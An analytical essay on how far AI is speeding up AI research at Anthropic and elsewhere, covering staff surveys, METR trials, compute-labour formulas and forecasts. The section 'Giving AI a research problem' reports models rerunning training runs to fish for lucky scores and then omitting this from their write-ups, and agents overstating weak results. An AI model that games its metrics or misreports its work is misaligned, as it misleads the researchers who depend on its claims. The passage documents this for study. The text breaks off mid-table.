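| Date | Respondents | Model | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Heavy users | Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff who chose to take part | Mythos Preview | About 4 (median) |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff speaking informally | Internal models | About 12 |

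People who like a tool are more likely to volunteer for a poll about it, so the figure of 4 may be too high for the typical researcher. Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, too few to establish much. If 6 of 18 randomly chosen people give the same answer, the share of all staff who would give it could be anywhere from about 13% to 59%.

METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, on Opus 4.6, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a negative one. A survey from August 2025 was better designed. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length, and studied records of how staff used its coding tool, which don't depend on memory.

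It is also unclear what people mean when they say that AI quadruples their output. On Redwood Research's strict interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Cotra, who passes on the informal figure of 12, similarly describes a tenfold uplift as doing ten days of work in each calendar day. That is worth much more than a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate.

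Respondents may mean something looser, such as producing four times as many programs and charts. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of eight, but the dashboard is worth only two hours of the team's time. The researcher worked eight times as fast, but the hour was only twice as valuable. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a larger survey in May.

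### Randomised trials

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do and recorded their time. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it slowed them down by 20%. Even after finishing, they believed AI had made them faster.

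On these figures, a task that took an hour without AI took about 72 minutes with it. The developers had expected about 46 minutes, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.6. If Anthropic's staff overestimate theirs by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4 is really about 2.5. This correction is rough because most of the developers had little practice with the coding tool, and one who had more was 38% faster with AI. Anthropic's researchers use such tools every day, and the models have become much better since early 2025.

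In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and again randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI (METR, 2026). But many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues say the data do not reliably show AI's current effect, and think the data probably understate it.

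The refusals alone could remove most of the gain from the measurement. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and the other half work 1.1 times as fast. If everyone in the faster half refuses to take part, the measured gain will be only 10%.

In November 2026 METR piloted a study design in which every participant uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot, which gave participants eight hours of active human work to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released four months apart. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

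The pilot used a single task, which suits AI well because success can be measured with a clock. It also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so the full uplift from Fable 5 is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6. For example, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as productive on this task, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as productive.

Still, the pilot's result suggests that the rise in self-reported uplift is at least partly real. Reported uplift doubled between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and the pilot found almost as large a difference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them and still be roughly right about how much that help has grown over a few months.

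### Counting what AI does

Companies also publish figures on how much work their models do. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The increase for the second quarter was eightfold, and Anthropic had warned that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The most enthusiastic informal reports describe a gain of about 12-fold, so the average line of new code must be worth much less than a line people used to write by hand.

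According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. A simple formula shows why productivity can grow so much less than the amount of code. If coding accounts for a third of the value of research and nothing else changes, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. By the same formula, 45 times as much code multiplies it by 3.6.

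The formula assumes that the new code is as good as the old. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject roughly half of AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. If much of Anthropic's new code needs rewriting, the real gain is smaller.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though people still supervised this work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't check whether experienced researchers would have given the same ratings. A model that rates work from another model's account of it may also be too generous, because models tend to oversell their research.

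Even a perfect rating would measure only who led the work, not how much sooner the company finished it. If Claude completely took over 26% of the work, and the people this freed were just as productive on the rest, Anthropic would get through about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with the other 74% would raise that number, while the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it. It would also be lower if Claude mostly led extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

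In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures and concludes that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He uses half a year of model-generated ratings to project more than a year ahead. He also assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to hand over to Claude than the work it already leads.

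OpenAI's figures have similar limits. The Decoder reports that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but token output doesn't measure research progress. An agent can produce as many tokens repeating a failed experiment as it does making a discovery.

### Giving AI a research problem

A more direct approach is to give a model a research problem and see what it produces. Epoch AI did this with a problem that people had recently solved using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

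Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared over similar training times and the parts that broke the rules were removed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted its own. A researcher using either model would have had to check every claim.

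Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. Neither matched the original SDPO result, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. A shortage of ideas therefore can't be the only problem, since models that had the right idea available couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had.

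Epoch AI told its models which score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more open-ended task. It took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips to produce a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

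The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both sets of authors recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them poorly. They used small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with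 more than half of their model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own answers to the questions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent, nearly all the same faults appeared, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model.

Newer models do much better on tasks scored by a single number. In a Vals AI test, a model has 24 hours and one chip to find a way to compress a fixed dataset. Claude Fable 5.1's compressed file was 9% larger than that of NNCP, an existing human-made program, while Fable 5.2's was 0.6% larger.

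The gap is wider on ordinary professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, including planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

### Are discoveries arriving faster?

If AI made researchers several times as productive in every field, discoveries should be arriving noticeably faster. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speed-up in public records from security, mathematics and software optimisation.

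Security had sped up most. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI had found at least 18 of those 39. In half a year, the number of published flaws grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. Many of the extra discoveries may therefore be less important, though attackers often start using a flaw only months after its discovery.

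METR found that mathematics research had probably sped up, but the speedup was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of the papers' value. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. METR considered these solutions only weak evidence of a faster pace.

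Software optimisation is the closest of these fields to the search for compute multipliers, and METR found no clear acceleration there. One of the seven records is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to the speedrun, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and none of its gains came from AI.

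METR calls this something of a puzzle, since AI systems have set records on individual optimisation problems. Companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, and may have spent much less on these contests. AI laboratories also have good reason to keep efficiency improvements secret. Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 helps customers with frontier AI development, so its own researchers may get more help than outsiders. The public record is evidence against a broad surge in optimisation up to August, but it doesn't rule out one inside the laboratories.

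### Fast execution and weak judgment

These results are consistent with each other if AI is much better at carrying out research than at judging which research is worth doing. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but someone had already decided that the smaller model was worth making. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to make such decisions themselves, and made them badly even though they could run the experiments.

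AI can produce new ideas in some areas, such as Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But a proposed counterexample is quick to check, so Claude could find out when it had gone wrong. By contrast, no program can check whether a dataset is convincing or whether a disappointing result is a reason to give up. A model may also misuse the checks that do exist by rerunning an experiment until it gets a lucky score, as the Epoch AI trial showed.

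Claude's research judgment is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But a person had chosen each project and brought it to that point, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to direct a whole project.

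A researcher who supplies the judgment and leaves the rest to AI can still work much faster. Suppose judgment takes a share *s* of the researcher's original working time and AI doesn't speed it up, while everything else becomes *k* times as fast. The uplift is then

$$U = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

| Time spent on judgment | Other work 3 times as fast | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work instant |
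|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A researcher who spends 40% of their time on judgment and the rest on coding and analysis could truthfully say that AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, yet get only 2.2 times as much research done. If AI doesn't speed up judgment, researchers could get 12 times as much done only if judgment took no more than about 8% of their original time, even if everything else took no time. So either Anthropic's researchers need very little time for judgment, AI already speeds that up too, or the informal reports are too high.

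Weak ideas can still be useful if testing them takes little of the researchers' time. Suppose one in ten human ideas works, but only one in fifty of a model's. The model then has to test 500 ideas to find the ten improvements that people would find in 100. If it also reports 40 false improvements due to chance, a person has to check 50 claims to find the ten real ones. More chips would make the extra experiments possible, but the checking would reduce the time that AI saves the researchers.

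Most of the research behind Mythos Preview was done when heavy users reported that AI sped up their work about 2x. If they overestimated as much as the developers in METR's study did, the true speedup was about 1.3x, which is too small to have caused most of the jump in capability.

By autumn 2026 the uplift was probably much larger. Dividing the informal figure of 12 by the same factor gives 7 to 8, though casual remarks are weak evidence and the correction may no longer apply. The pilot and the trend in self-reports make an uplift of 3 or more seem plausible. The failures of agents working alone don't contradict this, because Anthropic's researchers can supply the judgment those agents lacked.

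## How faster research work turns into more capable models

When researchers do their own work three or four times as fast (an uplift of 3 or 4), progress on their company's models speeds up by less than that. The researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and part of each new model's improvement comes from a bigger training run. How much an uplift speeds up progress depends on how much these other inputs matter. Published estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress range from 3.5 to about 40.

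### Labour and experiment compute

Most of the debate uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's staff survey:

$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

S is the pace of software progress, meaning how fast a company finds compute multipliers. L is research labour and C is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of what it would be without AI, so an uplift of 4 makes L equal to 4. Doubling both inputs doubles S. Doubling labour alone raises S to 1.46, and doubling compute alone raises it to 1.37. Quadrupling labour with the same chips raises S to 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1.

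Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that more of one input can always partly make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers who are short of chips can, for instance, plan each experiment more carefully. But adding labour helps less and less. Doubling software progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times the labour, and quadrupling it takes 12 times.

L is uplift in the strict sense, where every researcher does everything faster by that factor. Greenblatt thinks multiplying the number of staff by the same factor would be much less useful. A company that runs hundreds of AI agents in parallel may be getting something closer to extra staff than to faster staff.

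The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

### From software progress to overall progress

Capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the contributions of software and training compute can be added together. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software and one third to larger training runs. On that split, a company that gains 15 points a year gets 10 from software and 5 from training compute. With a labour uplift of 4, it would get about 21 points from software and still 5 from training compute, for a total of 26, or about 1.75 times the old pace.

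Doubling the pace to 30 points a year would require 25 points from software, 2.5 times as many as before. According to the formula, that would take an uplift of 5.3. The table shows how much the required uplift depends on the exponent.

| Exponent on labour | Software pace at 4× uplift | Overall pace at 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
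| 0.55 | 2.1× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Software's share of progress is uncertain too. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts it at perhaps 60 to 80%. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the tenfold estimate makes software's share 59%, and doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 6. With twofold software progress, the share would be 30% and the necessary uplift 14; with fiftyfold, they would be 71% and 5.

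Some apparent software progress may also need no new research. Epoch AI describes experiments in which most of the measured gain since the LSTM came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. Faster researchers would not speed up the part of this progress that comes only from scaling up. If only a third of progress responded to research, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of 12.

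By this formula, AI could have contributed only a little to Mythos Preview. While Anthropic did most of the research for that model, the true uplift was probably about 1.3, which makes overall progress 10% faster. Over six months, this adds 0.7 points on Anthropic's index, but Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend. Even an uplift of 2, which heavy users reported, would add only about 2 points over six months.

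### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra applies the same reasoning in reverse. She interprets METR's report to mean that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, which would require compute multipliers to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes the exponent on labour one half. The labour uplift is therefore the square of the increase in software progress, or a factor of 4 to 9.

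That would have been enough when the speedup began, but faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose a company's research effort has to grow 1.6-fold a year to keep progress steady, which is the growth it would get from tripling its experiment compute every year with no change in labour. If software progress runs at 2.5 times its old pace for six months, the company uses up 15 months' worth of ideas instead of 6. Because of the extra nine months' worth, each further improvement takes 1.4 times as much research effort (1.6<sup>0.75</sup>). To keep the faster pace, the uplift must rise from 5.3 to about 10. After a full year, it must be about 19.

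Cotra reaches a similar figure, suggesting that the necessary uplift is now perhaps 10, and notes that this fits informal reports of about 12 from Anthropic's staff. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which weakens this support, and correcting for that lowers the reported figure to 7 or 8. But METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's own effect is a speedup of 1.7 times rather than a doubling. By Greenblatt's formula, that speedup took an uplift of 3.5 at the start and would take 5.4 after six months, both below the corrected figure.

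If ideas are getting harder to find, that would also explain why Anthropic's pace on the public index stayed much the same while reported uplift rose from 2 in late 2025 to about 12 in autumn 2026. Researchers may have needed most of the extra help to maintain the faster pace. Alternatively, the reported figures may be too high, or human discoveries may have contributed more of the early progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but the supporting analysis is secret.

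### When research effort feeds on itself

Economists use a number called the returns to research, *r*, to describe how quickly ideas get harder to find. If total research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Suppose effort has been tripling every year. If software efficiency has also been tripling, *r* is 1. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3).

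This number matters most if AI comes to do all the research. Doubling software efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, their extra work more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the feedback dies out. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. It also cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's objection that these estimates assume software progress of only threefold a year, which is probably too slow and would make the estimates of *r* too low.

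When compute for experiments is scarce, *r* must be higher for the feedback to speed up. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with a fixed number of chips multiplies research effort by only 1.46, so *r* would have to exceed 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55). In the example above, the feedback would speed up if software efficiency rose tenfold a year but not if it rose threefold, and the evidence on software progress is too poor to rule out either rate.

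### Anthropic's fortyfold figure

In April, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4 and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. If the pace of progress equals uplift raised to a power *a*, then 40<sup>*a*</sup> = 2, and *a* = ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. An uplift of 4 would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

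Greenblatt is "very skeptical" of this estimate in the Redwood Research post. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast, though 40 is outside the range where he trusts the formula. He suggests, more charitably, that Anthropic may have meant a score of 40 on its own loose survey, which would correspond to a much smaller true uplift. His own guess at the true uplift in April was about 1.55, and ten times that is 15.5, still three times what his formula requires.

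In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa examines Anthropic's related statement that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling, although he does not discuss the fortyfold figure. Kwa expects a doubling at an uplift of about 3.5. He calculates an uplift of 2.8 from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that uplift corresponds to research progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa thinks this can be consistent with Anthropic's statement, because one number describes researchers and the other describes the whole research process. These are Kwa's personal views, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

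| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, for METR | 3.5 | Counts software progress only |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 5.3 | Software supplies two thirds of progress |
| Cotra, when the speedup began | 4–9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | About 8 | Greenblatt's understanding of its model |
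| Cotra, after several months | About 10 | Ideas have become harder to find |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 | Unpublished |

The gap between 5 and 40 comes mainly from how strongly experiment compute limits research, and less from software's share of progress. Counting only software progress, as Kwa does, lowers Greenblatt's figure from 5.3 to 3.5. Raising it to 40 while software supplies two thirds of progress would require reducing the exponent on labour from 0.55 to 0.25.

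Company budgets partly support a low exponent on labour. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company gets the most from its money by spending on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, cites Epoch estimates that staff cost less than research compute. If a company spends three dollars on experiment compute for every dollar on researchers, the exponent on labour is 0.25 and a doubling takes an uplift of 39. Anthropic may have reasoned this way. But good researchers are scarce, and a company that can't hire as many as it wants will spend less on them than their contribution justifies.

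The other way to reach 40 is to assume that labour and compute are poor substitutes. A more general formula allows for this:

$$S = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. As σ approaches 0, progress depends only on the scarcer input. If σ is 0.5, an uplift of 4 makes software progress 1.7 times as fast, and even unlimited labour makes it only 2.2 times as fast, so overall progress never doubles. If σ is about 0.55, overall progress doubles at an uplift of 40, which is Anthropic's figure. Greenblatt thinks the true relationship is closer to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1).

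Events since April seem to favour the lower conversions. Anthropic's estimates of the increase in overall progress approached a doubling, while its staff informally reported a labour uplift of about 12. But this comparison assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. With an exponent of 0.25 on labour, an uplift of 12 would double overall progress if Anthropic also had 1.5 times its usual experiment compute. So the low exponent could be right if the company bought more chips for research.

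### Whether faster researchers lead a company to buy more chips

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to do so. A laboratory needs both experiments to run and chips to run them on, so if AI lets a team prepare four times as many experiments, extra chips become more valuable. A company that was content with its supply would now want more.

Under Greenblatt's formula, a company's best choice is to increase experiment compute by the same factor as labour, provided that chip prices and the value of software progress to the company stay the same. Quadrupling both makes software progress four times as fast, whereas quadrupling labour alone makes it 2.1 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain from quadrupling both, and compute contributes 45%.

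METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli divides that 80% between AI and experiment compute in the ratio 55 to 45. Barlark gives the resulting split of the total acceleration as 44% AI, 36% experiment compute and 20% unexplained.

The argument also lowers the uplift that researchers need to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, from 5.3 with the usual supply of chips to 2.5 if experiment compute grows in step with labour. In that case, Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if its staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

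Greater use of compute may still have contributed to the acceleration, even though METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Denain and Wu explain that companies also use compute before the final training run to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. This compute can grow much faster than training compute. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's interviews who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that the researcher could have used more chips.

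METR said it did not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the following year. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can add more compute. If so, the absence of a bottleneck is evidence that chips contribute to the acceleration.

### Could Anthropic have bought enough?

Anthropic's spending is already growing so quickly that increasing experiment compute to keep pace with faster research work looks difficult. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If experiment compute also normally grew fourfold a year, that growth was already part of the old trend, and only faster growth could speed up progress.

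Suppose researchers reached an uplift of 4 over one year and Anthropic responded in full. Its experiment compute would have grown sixteenfold that year while its total spending grew fourfold, so the share of compute going to experiments would have had to quadruple, for example from 10% to 40%. That is possible if the share started very low, but Anthropic would have had to take the chips from training and from serving paying customers.

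Taking chips from those uses gets more expensive as the company takes more. It would first give up the least valuable work, then work it would rather keep. Buying new chips in a hurry can also cost more than ordering them in advance. Tadepalli acknowledges that a constant price is probably unrealistic. If the price of compute rises in proportion to C<sup>γ</sup>, the company's best choice becomes

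$$C = L^{0.55/(0.55 + \gamma)}$$

The table applies this to an uplift of 4. The third column splits the gain between labour and compute only, and the last column also includes the 20% that METR attributed to other causes.

| Rise in price with each doubling of compute | Experiment compute chosen | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
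| 1.5-fold | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.6× | 77% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

Even a modest price rise changes the result greatly. If each doubling makes compute 1.5 times as expensive, the company doubles its experiment compute instead of quadrupling it, and AI again accounts for more than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which matches the joint gain in the table. Calculated the same way as the headline figure of 44%, AI's share would be 64%.

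Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if Anthropic made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Barlark reports that Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories did not think about how to divide their compute every month. They surely do, but planning does not give them more chips. With an uplift of 4, a third of the adjustment means about 1.5 times the usual experiment compute, which seems realistic for a company already expanding fourfold a year while serving a growing number of customers.

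If labour and compute are poor substitutes, more of the progress should be attributed to compute. With σ at 0.5, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 1.7 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it 4 times as fast. The company would therefore pay more for extra chips. Tadepalli finds that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling. The interviews give this case some support, since researchers who complain about compute evidently can't easily replace it with more of their own work.

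A much higher exponent on labour would make METR's figure easier to defend. Barlark says this would take a split of about 90 to 10 between labour and compute, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Companies seem to spend more on research compute than on researchers, which suggests that compute has the larger share.

The argument is sound in principle, but 44% is probably too low for AI's share. That figure holds only if Anthropic expanded experiment compute as fast as its researchers sped up, at no extra cost per chip. A share of 55 to 65% seems more realistic if compute gets separate credit. This range is a rough judgment based on Greenblatt's exponents and METR's 80%, which is itself a guess.

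### Whether AI gets credit for the compute

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the effect of extra experiment compute as part of AI's share, because the compute only became so useful once AI had sped up the researchers. In that case, 80% and 44% could both be right, because they measure different things.

Suppose a company's labour and experiment compute both quadruple, and its software progress becomes four times as fast. Without AI, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra chips and its pace would not have changed, so AI accounts for the whole increase. With AI but without the extra chips, its pace would have been 2.1 times the original, so the chips account for 62% of the increase. The two shares add up to 162% because much of the increase needed both. This overlap exists however the credit is divided, though a logarithmic split makes the shares add up to 100% by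 convention.

If a company buys more compute because AI has sped up its researchers, that compute counts towards AI-attributable acceleration, since the company would not have bought it without AI. Anthropic's safety policy is less clear about how to count such purchases. As Cotra describes the policy, it distinguishes acceleration that AI's automation of research could plausibly explain from acceleration caused by faster growth in compute or other inputs, and this extra compute fits both categories.

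Compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway should be counted under the other causes, not under AI's help with research. Suppose experiment compute reached twice its old trend, but rising sales would have taken it to 1.5 times the trend even if AI hadn't helped with research. The compute due to sales would then make software progress 20% faster (1.5<sup>0.45</sup>), and the extra chips that were worth buying only because of AI's help would add another 14%. Separating the two effects requires monthly records of how much compute went to experiments and why the company added it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but one snapshot can't show how the division changed as AI sped up the research.

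## What each explanation implies for forecasts and safety rules

If Anthropic's April gain came from using more chips, rivals can match it by buying more chips too. If it came from AI-assisted research, Anthropic's newer models should help produce further gains. The table shows what each explanation would imply if it were the only one, though several probably contributed.

| Explanation | Pace after the jump | How rivals catch up | Do gains feed further gains? |
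|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Unchanged | They may not be behind | No |
| Larger pretraining runs | Old pace until the next size tier | By buying chips | Only through higher revenue |
| RL and longer reasoning | Faster until RL takes a large share of compute | By buying chips and practice tasks, or imitating the leader's outputs | Partly, since strong models help make tasks and solutions |
| Human discoveries | Old pace from a higher level | By rediscovering the method or hiring people who know it | No |
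| AI-assisted research | Faster, and perhaps still rising | By using equally good AI in their own research | Yes |

Jumps caused by scaling are the easiest to forecast, because companies order chips and build data centres long before they train on them. It is hardest to forecast a jump caused by a secret discovery, but the developer's lead may be short. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek published its own method and a comparable model about four months later.

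AI-assisted research could give one company a growing lead over its rival, but only if it has much better AI for research. The near tie between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that Anthropic has no such advantage over OpenAI.

### Two forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, one commentator calculated what would happen if the jump started a new trend, though they did not consider this path likely. They used a slope ratio of about 3, roughly the middle of Anthropic's ratios, to cut the doubling time of time horizons from three months to one. They also converted the jump into 2.86 doublings, which raised the horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. By mid-2027, models would be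 completing tasks that take a person 300 years.

The forecast of monthly doubling was wrong from the start. METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview had an upper bound of 55 hours, well below the forecast's 87. By September, monthly doubling would have produced a horizon of about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks. The measurements Kinniment and colleagues published in November put the best models at about one working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Doubling at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives 46 hours in September, which is close to the measured horizon. The monthly forecast failed because it treated a gain between two models as a rate that would continue.

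Ignoring recent acceleration also led to a bad forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews her 14 January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She had relied mostly on the 2019 to 2025 trend, in which horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later and scored about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about 5 for its predecessor. By the autumn, the best models had reached her 80th percentile.

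Extending the faster trend of the reasoning-model era would have been more accurate than both predictions. This fits the view that RL raised the pace in 2024, but that view also implies a slowdown to the earlier pace once RL takes up much of a company's compute. Even with that slowdown, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

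### Extrapolating to superintelligence

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led to much bolder forecasts. Cotra argued in November that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. She reasoned that AI already speeds up Anthropic's researchers perhaps tenfold, that better models will speed them up more, and that those researchers will then build better models even sooner.

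She cautions that the conclusion holds only if the acceleration compounds, that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, and that she had not seen the redacted evidence behind METR's view of AI's role.

Compounding greatly changes the forecast. The table shows by what factor the length of tasks that models can complete would grow under different assumptions. In the two compounding cases, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

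| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
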